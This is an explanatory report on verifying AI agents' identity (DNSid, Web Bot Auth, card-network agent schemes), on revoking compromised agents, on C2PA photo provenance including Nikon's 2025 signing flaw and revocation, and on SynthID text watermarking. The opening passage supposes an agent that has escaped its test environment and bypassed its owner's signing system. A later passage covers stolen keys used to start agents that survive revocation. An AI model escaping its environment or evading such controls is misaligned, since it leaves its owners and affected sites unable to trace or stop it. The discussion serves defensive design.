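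If the researcher's network had signed every request that left the lab, WorkOS would have had a domain name in its logs and could have contacted the domain's owner on 30 October, instead of waiting until at least 3 November for the researcher to write in. But a deliberate attacker would not sign requests. Signing also works only if the agent's traffic still passes through the system that signs it, and an agent that has escaped its test environment may have bypassed that system too.

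Signed identities are therefore most useful for agents that go wrong while still running on their owner's normal systems. If a purchasing agent orders 400 chairs instead of four, it has probably signed the order, so the shop knows whom to contact.

### A DNS record that names the owner

DNSid comes from Identity Digital, which says it runs more than 34 million domains (Domain Brief, *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*). The company spun the project out in September 2026 as a business called Known. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, had joined the project in July (Constantin 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*). He wants to know what authority an agent has, where that authority comes from, who is liable for the agent's behaviour and why anyone should trust it. DNSid mainly addresses liability, and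 it does so only by identifying an owner.

The design is set out by Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*. The owner gives the agent a domain name and publishes one signed DNS record under it. For the supplier's agent at invoices.supplier.example, the record would contain:

| Part of the record | What it gives the verifier |
|---|---|
| Accountable domain | supplier.example, whose registered owner answers for the agent |
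| Link to the owner's key | The key that signs this record and most log entries |
| Link to the agent's key | The key the agent uses in its daily work |
| Link to the status page | Whether the identity is active, retired or revoked |
| Log reference | Where to find the history of the identity |
| Signature | Proof that the owner's key signed the rest of the record |

A customer's payment agent would then make these checks:

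1. It looks up the record, fetches the owner's key from supplier.example and checks the signature.
2. It connects to the invoicing agent and checks its web certificate as usual.
3. It finds the log entry that created the identity. Both the owner's key and the agent's key must have signed this entry.
4. It confirms that the agent's current key is the one in that entry, or that the log records each change of key since.
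5. It checks the status page to see whether the identity is still active.

The owner's signature stops a fraudster from naming a bank as his agent's owner, and the agent's signature stops a company from claiming an agent that isn't its own.

The record identifies a domain, but not necessarily a recognisable person or company. An owner can choose a meaningless name such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example, and finding out who registered it may require help from the registrar or a court. Ihsanullah presents this as a privacy feature. If the researcher had used such a name, WorkOS would have known where to send a complaint but perhaps not who would receive it. When a platform hosts agents for its users, the platform is accountable and has to identify the user from its own records.

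ANS is much broader than DNSid and requires every agent to go through a registration authority. In DNSid, owners publish their own records without anyone's approval, so there is no issuer to pay or for a browser maker or anyone else to discipline. The fraudster at payments-supplier.example could publish a valid record naming his own domain as accountable, and DNSid does not try to judge whether an owner is honest. It protects privacy best when each agent has a separately registered domain, which would also benefit a company that earns its money from domains.

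### A history without an agreed format

DNSid does more than web certificates to help investigate past events. In Ihsanullah's example, an agent signs a financial report, passes work to other agents and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor wants to know who was responsible and which key was valid at the time. The certificate may have expired by then. If the owner has sold the domain, the buyer now controls the server at that address, so it can't be relied on for the seller's old keys.

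DNSid records the creation of each identity, its key changes and its revocation or retirement in an append-only log. The log has to preserve the public keys, or a lasting way to retrieve them, because an auditor can't check an old signature with just a hash of the key.

The June draft lets an owner choose the form of the log, which may be a blockchain, a log like those in Certificate Transparency, or a private log with restricted access. Separate documents are supposed to define how each kind of log writes and proves its entries, but the draft doesn't supply any of them. Two companies could both follow the draft and still be unable to read each other's logs. This gap affects not only old records but also the basic question of who answers for an agent, because the payment agent needs the log's first entry to confirm the link between the invoicing agent and its owner.

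Letting owners choose the log also makes the log a weaker check on them. Chrome decides which Certificate Transparency logs it accepts, and anyone can read those logs. A DNSid owner could run its own private log and try to show an auditor one history and a customer another. Outside witnesses could make this harder, but the draft makes them optional.

DNSid is still one company's proposal, and its current draft expires on 31 December 2026. Domain Brief describes several rivals. Verisign wants two new kinds of DNS record for finding agents. Groundmark, a project from Elliot Noss, former head of the domain company Tucows, relies on an identity service to confirm who operates an agent. The service must disclose how it checked, so a verifier would learn more than it would from a label such as "Gold". The IETF held a special session in July on how agents could find one another, but the session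 did not immediately lead to a working group.

### Signing each web request

Web Bot Auth helps websites recognise automated visitors. Sites usually identify these visitors by a line of text naming their software or by their internet addresses, but anyone can copy the text, and customers of the same cloud company may share an address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), proposes using signatures instead.

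Suppose a company runs a shopping agent from shopper.example:

1. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard address on its site.
2. For each request, the agent signs the name of the site it is visiting and the address of its own keys, along with a start and end time. It follows RFC 9421, an existing IETF standard for signing web requests.
3. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
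4. The site applies its own rules. It might let the agent in, limit how many pages it can load, or block it.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at shopper.example signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A company can also escape a bad reputation by moving to a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. They also warn that sites can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since most web requests are unsigned.

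The signature must cover the name of the site, but it may also leave out the page and the contents of the request. Anyone who obtains such a request could reuse its signature at the same site with different contents until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. This is acceptable for a crawler that only reads public pages. A shopping agent should also sign any quantity or delivery address in its request, which the draft allows but doesn't require.

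Early users include Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, and Browserbase, which supplies web browsers to AI applications. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists both as partners. Cloudflare has needed a way to register the keys of many businesses that run agents on Amazon's AgentCore service. Websites can check signatures themselves or leave this to a company like Cloudflare, whose network receives the requests first.

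The standard is behind schedule. The IETF approved a working group in October 2025 and expected it to submit specifications for approval by April 2026. Meunier and Major's draft had not been submitted by 1 September 2026, the date of its first working-group version.

The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, also limits the work to websites meant mainly for people. It excludes APIs and communication between agents, so the standard isn't aimed at cases like WorkOS's internal tool or two companies' agents settling an invoice. Developers could still use the same signatures in those cases, but they would have to agree on the remaining rules themselves.

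### Visa and Mastercard

Payment networks are already building on these signatures. In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signatures against keys that Visa lists. Each signature covers both the site and the page, and includes a one-time number to prevent reuse. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents, and replaces the customer's card number with a token tied to a particular agent.

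A card network can enforce its rules more easily than most certificate issuers can. It already decides which banks and shops may use its system and who bears the loss when a payment is fraudulent. If it refuses payments from unregistered agents, developers who want their agents to pay with its cards will have to register them, much as certificate authorities had to log their certificates for Chrome to accept them.

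An agent on Visa's list could still buy something the customer never wanted. The shop also needs evidence that the customer approved this purchase, and a signature from the agent's operator doesn't provide it.

### Who decides which agents get in

Cloudflare helped write Web Bot Auth, checks the signatures for many websites and keeps its own list of approved agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that new and unusual agents start at a disadvantage if the accepted sign of a good agent depends on one network's registry and policy. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* raises a similar concern about a company that wants both to verify agents and to decide which ones are trusted.

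Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* made the related argument that Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers may shut out academic researchers and small start-ups, while large AI companies can pay websites for access. Signatures could make such blocking easier to enforce, because a site can admit only a short list of known operators.

Cloudflare replies that registries should be open. In its proposal, a registry is just a list of addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write one, and a website can import the ones it trusts. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* also stresses that publishers decide which bots to welcome. The protocol doesn't require an agent to register with anyone, and the working group has promised to avoid architectural bottlenecks.

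This is a good answer at the protocol level. A small developer can publish a key for almost nothing and ask a website to accept it. But few website owners will compare lists of bots, just as few people examine the root store in their browser. Most will probably keep their provider's default settings, which would give the provider much of the power that browser makers have over certificate authorities.

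On the web, that power has helped keep issuers careful. But browser makers judge a limited number of certificate authorities, usually with published rules and public discussion of the authorities' failures. A company that judges thousands of agents is likely to automate most decisions, and a small developer may never learn why a site blocked its agent. Cloudflare's reply would be more convincing if large websites used competing lists, and if every list published its criteria and offered a way to appeal.

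Lists can also contain information that nobody has checked. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file in which an agent's operator identifies itself and states the agent's purpose and expected request rate. A website can easily detect an agent that exceeds its stated rate, but it has no comparable way to check whether a "research" crawler is really collecting training data for a commercial model.

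### Software, owner and permission

People who call an agent "verified" may mean they know which software it is, who answers for it, or what it is allowed to do. These are separate claims, and different people can vouch for each. Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to spend up to $2,000 on chairs by Friday.

| Claim | Example | Who can vouch for it | Can a certificate carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
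| Which software this is | Version 4.2.7 of the purchasing agent | The developer, or hardware that can attest to the running code | Only as a label |
| Who answers for it | The company that owns shopper.example | The domain's owner, or an issuer that has checked the company | Yes |
| What it may do | Spend up to $2,000 on chairs by Friday | The office manager or her employer | Poorly |

Certificates are best at showing who answers for an agent, because a company's domain and legal name change slowly and an issuer can check them before signing the certificate.

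A certificate can also include a version number, but as with ANS, that doesn't prove which code is running. Even evidence from the machine itself may cover only the program that calls an AI model and not the model, if the model runs on another company's servers.

Permission is the hardest claim to put in a certificate because it changes with every task. The issuer also doesn't know what the office manager wants. She could approve a purchase in the morning and cancel it after lunch, while the agent's certificate remains valid for weeks. A separate token that expires on Friday, or after the agent has spent the $2,000, works better.

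Researchers had proposed ways to provide all three kinds of information before most of the current schemes appeared. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as its model. The identifier would lead to information such as safety certifications and whom to contact if the system malfunctioned, a detail that WorkOS lacked.

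*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for linking an agent's actions to its user or another responsible party, controlling how agents interact, and detecting and undoing harm. DNSid covers part of the first task. Neither DNSid nor Web Bot Auth can undo an agent's actions, such as an order for 400 chairs.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, deals most directly with permission. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people log in to one service through another and give apps limited access to their accounts. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do. The shop could then check the office manager's $2,000 limit separately from the agent's identity.

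The design also translates instructions in ordinary language into access rules that software can enforce. This is convenient but risky, because an instruction such as "buy some chairs for the new office" doesn't specify a price or quantity. If an AI model fills in the missing details, the user should approve the resulting limits before the agent receives the token. Otherwise a purchase she didn't intend may pass every check.

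Meunier and Major separate identity from permission. Their draft allows several parties to sign one request, for example an agent and the remote browser it uses, but the extra signature doesn't express consent or delegation. Ihsanullah includes an optional log entry that records one agent granting authority to another, with limits and an expiry date. The company receiving the request still has to decide whether the first agent had that authority to give.

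### Cancelling a compromised agent

If a thief copies the purchasing agent's private key, the agent's owner has to cancel the key, withdraw the agent's permissions and stop any other agents it has started.

Web Bot Auth has no revocation system. If a key is stolen, the owner removes the key from its website, and other sites stop accepting it when they next refresh their copies of the owner's keys. The sample settings in the draft let a site keep its copy for 24 hours, during which the thief can continue signing requests. Under the draft's rules, a site that tries to refresh but can't reach the owner's server keeps the old copy. Meunier and Major have a good reason for this rule, since a brief outage would otherwise cancel all the owner's keys everywhere. But a thief might keep a stolen key working by flooding the owner's server with traffic, which is a version of the soft-fail problem that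 browsers had with revocation.

DNSid is stricter. The owner can revoke the identity with a separate key, even if a thief controls the agent's key. A verifier must check the status page before a new interaction, and if the page is unavailable, it must not report the identity as verified and active. The application may still go ahead, so a shop that cares more about sales than fraud can ignore the failed check. Ihsanullah makes revocation permanent. The owner has to create a new identity, which starts without the old one's history, so a company that has spent years building a reputation may hesitate to revoke an identity on suspicion alone.

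Cancelling the key doesn't automatically cancel the agent's permissions. The agent may hold access tokens for an email account, a card token for payments and login sessions at several shops. A shop might check the agent's signature once and then issue a session that lasts for days. The owner therefore needs a list of these permissions and a way to cancel each one with the service that accepts it. After its incident, WorkOS revoked or replaced the credentials for every service connected to the exposed tool. Short-lived tokens reduce this work because any the owner misses soon expire.

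The agents it started may be harder to find. A purchasing agent might ask one agent to compare prices and another to arrange delivery, each with its own key and tokens. On the web, removing a root certificate from the trusted list also cuts off the certificates that depend on it. Revoking an agent doesn't cut off the agents it started if each has an independent credential. The thief could use the stolen permissions to start a new agent that would keep working after the owner revoked the original.

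A safer design would link each agent's permission to the one above it and require the lower permission to have equal or narrower limits and no later expiry date. A shop would have to check the whole chain for every important action, including whether anyone had revoked a permission higher up. These checks add delay and rely on more servers that can fail, but a few seconds' delay is acceptable for a $2,000 order. The owner should also keep its own record of every agent started on its behalf, because DNSid's delegation entries are optional and Web Bot Auth has none.

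## Content Credentials and the Nikon revocation of 2025

A shop that learns an AI agent's key was stolen can refuse the agent's next order. Withdrawing trust from a photograph is harder, because people may already have thousands of copies, each with a signature that still matches. In September 2025 Nikon announced that it was revoking every certificate its cameras had used to sign photographs, but the common tools for checking those photographs kept accepting them.

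The signed records, known as Content Credentials, follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a joint project of more than 300 organisations and individuals. The standard uses the same kind of certificate as the web but has its own list of trusted issuers.

### Signing a picture of a flood

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of the record in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*. The camera puts them together roughly like this:

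1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when the photographer took it and with which model of camera. One compulsory assertion lists actions, such as "created" or "edited".
2. It calculates a hash of the image and stores it in a second compulsory assertion, so nobody can move the record to a different picture without detection.
3. It lists the assertions in a structure called a claim, signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.
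4. If it is online, it can send a hash to a time-stamp authority, a service that returns a signed statement of the time.

When a picture editor crops the photograph, the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard therefore makes a new record, which lists the crop and refers to the original photograph as an "ingredient". The program also checks the original record and saves the result of that check.

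A newspaper's software can then check the file. The main steps in version 2.2 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, are to recalculate the hashes, check the signature, and follow the certificates up to an issuer on the software's trust list. The software also confirms that the certificate was in date and may check whether it had been revoked.

If every check passes, the newspaper knows that nobody has altered the picture or the record since the last signature, and that the signer had a certificate from an accepted issuer. It still can't tell whether the flood was real, because the photographer could have staged the scene or put a false caption on a genuine picture of a different flood. C2PA says that it doesn't judge whether the information in its records is true.

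A camera will also sign a genuine photograph of a screen that shows a fake. Sony has tried to close this gap with technology that, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*, can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, the service covered only still photographs, and a staged scene with real people would presumably pass.

The certificate doesn't usually identify the photographer either. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard leaves out attribution to people and organisations to protect privacy, although some groups are developing extensions for it. A camera can record a photographer's name, as Nikon's does, but the core standard has no procedure for confirming it. A C2PA certificate therefore identifies a product, whereas a DV certificate identifies a domain and an EV certificate a company.

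### What the assurance levels grade

A company that wants its camera or program to sign records has to go through C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in 2025. It signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product follows the standard and meets a set of security requirements. If C2PA accepts the product, it goes on a public list and can get certificates. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares this to the programmes that test Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. (The initiative is an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard and maintains free software for it.)

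The programme has two assurance levels. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the CA SSL.com, Level 2 requires stricter controls than Level 1, some of them in hardware. Applicants have to describe how their product creates and stores its keys and how it prevents unauthorised signing. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) show four levels in the design, so stricter ones may follow.

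The CA writes the level into each certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* adds that one copy of a product can get a lower level than the product's maximum. For example, a phone app with a maximum of Level 2 might get only a Level 1 certificate on a handset that can't prove its software is intact.

These levels could mislead people in much the same way as "Gold" in the Agent Name Service. A level rates how hard it should be for someone to steal a product's key or tamper with the product, but a picture editor could misread "Level 2" as "more likely to be true". A staged photograph from a Level 2 camera has a higher level than an unstaged one from a Level 1 app.

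It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone tests the products. C2PA says in its FAQs that the programme's administrators vet them against stringent requirements. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that participants in the first phase would attest to their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Staff can find design weaknesses by reading a company's description of its own product, but they are less likely to find a flaw in an obscure camera menu that way.

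### Issuers without a public log

CAs issue the certificates, as they do for websites. Any CA that meets C2PA's certificate policy can apply to join the trust list. Makers of cameras and programs buy the certificates from CAs, which set their own fees. SSL.com asks applicants for proof that C2PA has accepted their product, then checks the organisation's identity.

C2PA manages the trust list and can hold CAs to its policy, so its role is roughly that of browser makers on the web. But the companies it supervises also help to run it. Sony makes cameras that need certificates and was co-chair of C2PA's steering committee in December 2026. Google has a similar conflict when it judges rival CAs, but it can enforce a removal on its own through Chrome. C2PA depends on other companies' software to follow its list, and verifiers can also trust issuers that aren't on it.

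The move to the current list has been slow. Early products relied on an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, Verify, the public website for checking files, was still using the interim list after the freeze. The site was therefore checking photographs against issuers that C2PA had accepted before it had a formal programme for supervising them.

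C2PA publishes its lists of accepted issuers and products, but it has no equivalent of Certificate Transparency for the certificates themselves. The certificate rules in version 2.2 don't require proof of logging. Cloudflare was able to search a public record of certificates after the Fina incident. If a CA gave a forger a certificate for a Nikon camera, Nikon would have no such record and might find out only when a suspicious photograph appeared.

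A certificate log could work better for cameras than it does for websites, because a camera maker that enrols its own devices should already have an exact list of its certificates. Many website owners don't have such a list of their own.

### Nikon's first signing camera

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released version 2.00 of the software for its Z6III camera, making it the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service. The service was aimed mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work has to be especially trustworthy. Owners could download a certificate from the Nikon Imaging Cloud website and have their camera sign each picture.

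About a week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his method. The Z6III can combine several exposures into one photograph, and it accepted an unsigned file from another camera as one of them. The only exposure Horshack took with the Z6III was a black frame, shot with the lens cap on. The resulting picture of the words "Hacked by Horshack!" had a valid Nikon signature and passed the online verification tool.

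C2PA says in its FAQs that faking Content Credentials is "an infeasible task with today’s technology", because a forger would have to break the cryptography. Horshack instead got the camera to sign something it should not have signed, while its key stayed secret and every hash was correct. The service was a trial version (beta), which partly excuses the flaw, but Nikon had opened it to the public.

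Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, when *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (Nikon Rumors, 2025) appeared with the notice. Horshack kept working on the flaw and within weeks got the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

Later in September Nikon emailed everyone who had registered to say it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon Rumors reprinted the message in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Photographers could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of origin, even if they had used the service honestly, perhaps to document a news event.

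Nikon's revocation was a much tougher response than Entrust's in 2024, when Entrust took months to withdraw certificates from banks and airlines. Nikon had an easier decision because its service was only days old and no customer's website would stop working.

### Revoked signatures that still passed

The suspension stopped new photographers from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign photos. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera lost its certificate only when the owner next connected it to Nikon Imaging Cloud. A forger could avoid this by keeping the camera offline.

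Revocation should have made images from those cameras fail verification, and Horshack's images did fail when he forced a tool to check whether the certificate was still valid. But the available tools didn't make that check by default, so they still accepted the pug image. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported the same problem. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of c2patool, a free program for reading and writing these records, to turn the check on by default.

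Version 2.2 of the standard lets verifiers skip the online revocation query to the CA, because the query could reveal which picture someone is examining. If the software doesn't send the query or gets no reply, it adds a note to its results but doesn't reject the signature. The same soft-fail approach made revocation ineffective on the web. It is harder to justify for files, because a forger usually can't block the query. A live query would have shown that the certificate used to sign the pug image had been revoked.

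The defaults changed little over the following year. In February 2026, the settings page for the Content Authenticity Initiative's main free toolkit still showed the online revocation check switched off. A good alternative is a form of stapling, in which the camera or program stores a recent answer from the CA about the certificate's status inside the record. But the Initiative's *settings schema* showed in August 2026 that the toolkit didn't fetch revocation information to store as an assertion unless a developer enabled it. Encypher's verification tool also makes no revocation queries by default.

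Encypher's tool includes a copy of the trust lists, dated 11 August 2026. Verifiers could distribute revocations in the same way, much as Firefox does for website certificates. The revocation list would have to keep old entries indefinitely, but it would be short for a small service like Nikon's.

Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost exactly a year after its launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released an update for the Z6III in October, but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes related to lenses, exposure and menus, with no mention of signing.

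### Photographs that outlive their certificates

In 2050, long after the camera's certificate has expired, a historian may want to check the photograph of the flood. The time stamp is meant to make this possible. The software checks whether the certificate was valid at the stamped time. If the record has no trusted time stamp, the software uses the current date instead and rejects the signature because the certificate has expired. If the certificate was valid throughout 2026 and the photograph has a trusted time stamp from 3 March 2026, the historian's software will accept the signature.

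A photographer in a remote area may have no internet connection when she takes a picture. The camera can still sign it, and she can add a time stamp when she is back online, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. The stamp shows that the signed picture existed by that day, which could be weeks after she took it.

This moves some trust from the camera to the time-stamp authority. C2PA has a separate trust list for these authorities, and their time stamps stay valid after their certificates expire. But version 2.2 doesn't require anyone to check whether an authority's certificate has been revoked. A thief with stolen keys from both a camera and a time-stamp authority could sign a new forgery and backdate it.

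Revocation is more complicated than expiry, because the CA has to choose the date from which it applies. C2PA presents this as an advantage in its security guidance, since a CA can cancel a certificate's later signatures and leave earlier ones intact. If a thief stole a camera on 10 June, for example, the owner's pictures from May could remain valid, provided they had good time stamps.

It doesn't help with a flaw like Nikon's, which was there from the first day. The table shows what should happen to three invented photographs with accurate time stamps under two possible revocation dates.

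| Photograph | Signed | Revocation from 4 September | Revocation from 27 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest picture of a flood | 30 August | Passes | Fails |
| Forgery made with the flaw | 2 September | Passes | Fails |
| Another forgery | 10 September | Fails | Fails |

Nikon told its users that all their credentials were invalid. This included the credentials of genuine pictures, but it was safer than revoking only from the day Nikon confirmed the problem, which would have left any earlier forgeries valid. No date between the launch and that day would have separated any forgeries from the genuine pictures, because a time stamp shows when a signature existed but not how the picture got into the camera.

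Even an accurate revocation date might not invalidate every forgery. Under version 2.2, if a file contains a suitable "good" answer from the CA, software accepts it as proof that the certificate was not revoked at the time of signing. A forger who exploited a flaw before anyone discovered it could store such an answer, along with a time stamp. Even if the CA later backdated the revocation, software that followed these rules would not need to check with the CA again. Storing the answer protects privacy and makes old photographs easier to check, but the answer reflects only what the CA knew at the time of signing.

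Newspapers would then need other evidence to tell genuine pictures from forgeries. They could ask for what picture editors requested before cameras could sign images. A photographer might have the original files, other shots from the same minute, or the account of a colleague who was standing next to her.

### What labels do to belief

Most people will never run a verification tool. At most, they will see a label on a social media post, so the experience with EV badges is relevant. In the Chrome experiment, users behaved almost exactly the same with or without the badge. Experiments with labels on media have found larger effects, some of them unwelcome.

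*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 595 people in the US and UK. Participants judged images and videos in social media posts, with and without information about their origin. As supporters of the standard would hope, the information often lowered participants' trust in deceptive media, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images into one.

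But the researchers also tested incomplete or invalid records, which made some participants disbelieve honest media. People confused whether the record was sound with whether the picture was truthful. An honest photograph can easily end up with a broken record, for example if someone resizes it with an old program. The result is easier to believe because one of the researchers, Andy Parsons, led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which had no obvious interest in finding that its labels could backfire.

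Labeling content as AI-generated has similar side effects. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found, in tests with 4,976 people in the US and UK, that the label lowered belief in both true and false news headlines. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labeling headlines as false.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared label wordings in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*. They showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans across two experiments. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim that went with the image. But labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

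Labels can change what people believe, though the EV badge apparently didn't. The wording may partly explain the difference. "AI-generated" plainly describes the picture the viewer is looking at, while "Intuit Inc." meant nothing to most visitors to mint.com. An AI label also appears on the suspicious item, as a browser warning does, whereas the EV badge appeared on the safe one.

It may also come from the method, because these researchers asked people to rate posts, and someone scrolling through hundreds of videos will pay far less attention. The Chrome experiment avoided this problem, and a large platform could run a similar one by hiding its AI labels from some users and counting how often they shared the posts. Until then, the survey results are probably best treated as an upper limit.

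### What viewers infer from a missing label

A missing label can mislead people in opposite directions, depending on which labels they are used to. If a platform labels some AI-generated videos, viewers may assume that the unlabelled ones are real. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with news headlines. When they put warnings on some false headlines, participants rated the false headlines without a warning as more accurate.

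Viewers who get used to seeing a mark on genuine camera photographs may start to doubt pictures without one. Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA*, argue that the absence of C2PA data can itself lower trust. They reason from how the system works, not from an experiment, but the reaction of Feng's participants to incomplete records is consistent with their argument. People who can't sign their pictures, such as a witness with an old phone, would lose most. The Z6III, a camera that could sign them, cost about $2,700 when Nikon suspended its signing service.

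Few cameras sign their pictures at present, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a picture is fake, just as a missing EV badge was weak evidence that a website was fraudulent. A missing AI label is also weak evidence that a picture is real, because a forger can delete it from the file and some AI generators never add one.

### Records that platforms remove

Social media platforms usually change the size or quality of an uploaded picture, so the original hash no longer matches. C2PA acknowledges in its explanation of the standard that platforms routinely remove or corrupt the records when they do this. A hidden watermark can help software find a stored copy of the lost record, but only if someone added the watermark and kept that copy.

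In October 2025 the Washington Post tested eight social media platforms by uploading an OpenAI Sora video that carried Content Credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to open. As with Chrome's page information box, very few people are likely to look there.

The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had published 516 AI-generated posts across several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. This test was broader than the Post's single video, but it also included content whose origin the platforms would have had to detect by other means.

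Platforms don't always have to remove the record for technical reasons. A platform could check the original file as it arrives, save the result, and sign a new record for the smaller copy, as an editing program does after a crop. That would take some computing time and engineering work, and the platform might lose some engagement on popular AI videos. Nobody has the power over platforms that Chrome had over certificate authorities, and users are unlikely to notice if a platform drops Content Credentials.

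### Newsrooms as the main verifiers

Supporters of Content Credentials can reasonably reply that ordinary viewers were never the most important users. A newspaper's picture desk receives photographs from strangers, has to decide quickly whether to publish them, and has staff to check them. If the desk uses Content Credentials well, readers benefit without having to understand or even notice them, just as web users benefit from Certificate Transparency.

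In May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates to two Canon camera models, adds trusted time stamps and checks a picture's history. Sony offers a separate version of its service for newsrooms.

A news organisation can also interpret a missing record much better than the public can. If an agency gives all its staff photographers signing cameras and tells them to leave signing on, an unsigned picture from one of them is suspicious. The agency can keep a list of its cameras' certificates and check each photograph against it. When the software reports a problem, someone can call the photographer.

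The agency does need to turn on the revocation check in its software. In September 2025, a picture desk using the default settings would have accepted a forgery from a Nikon camera whose certificate had been revoked, with no more warning than any other user. If the CA doesn't answer, the agency should hold an important picture, since publication can usually wait a few minutes. It should also keep the original file so that it can check again if a camera maker later announces a flaw.

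Signing helps less with the pictures that are hardest to verify. Much of the first footage of a disaster comes from bystanders' phones through messaging apps and social media, so it often arrives with no provenance record. Journalists still have to compare the buildings, weather and shadows in it with other sources.

Newsrooms can also sign what they publish. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, has rules for certificates that identify a verified news publisher. The certificate must belong to that organisation alone, and the CA must revoke it if the publisher reports mishandling the key. These certificates are closer to EV because they name an organisation that people may have heard of. They could help a platform's software detect a fake BBC video that lacks the BBC's signature. The BBC reported in 2024 that most people in its own research said they trusted a picture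 more after seeing how its journalists had checked it. People tend to overstate such effects in surveys, and those readers were responding to the journalists' checks. Signed content can include a record of those checks, but journalists still have to do them.

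## Watermarks: marks without a certificate or an issuer's signature

When someone takes a screenshot of a newspaper's picture, the picture's signed provenance record is lost because the screenshot is a new file. A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it usually survives. OpenAI uses both on its images. According to InfoQ (2026), the company wants the signed record for the detail it can hold and the watermark for when the record is missing.

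A verifier learns much less from a watermark than from a signature. The watermark's detector calculates a score for how likely it is that a particular company's AI was used to create or edit the content, and it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

### Choosing words with a secret key

Google's watermarking system, SynthID, works differently for text and for images. The text version relies on a language model often having several good ways to continue a sentence. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic watermarks text from its model Claude with a version of the same method. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and readers won't mind which one they get.

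Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how SynthID uses that freedom. A small version works like this:

1. The program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to calculate a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to give every possible next token three scores, each 0 or 1. The same key and the same four tokens always produce the same scores.
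3. The model draws eight candidates at random in the usual way, so a likely word may appear several times.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The first score decides the first round, the second score the next and the third the final, with ties broken at random. The winner becomes the next token.

Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores of the tokens in a text and average them. Text written by a person should average about 0.5, because the writer didn't know the scores, while marked text should average higher.

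Longer texts provide stronger evidence of a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds per token, so a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 scores. About 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts of that length would have an average score of at least 0.52 by chance. With only 50 tokens, about 1 in 16 would.

The method also needs places where more than one next word would work. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word is right, so the method cannot leave a mark there. Computer code and factual passages have fewer such places, so they carry weaker watermarks than essays do.

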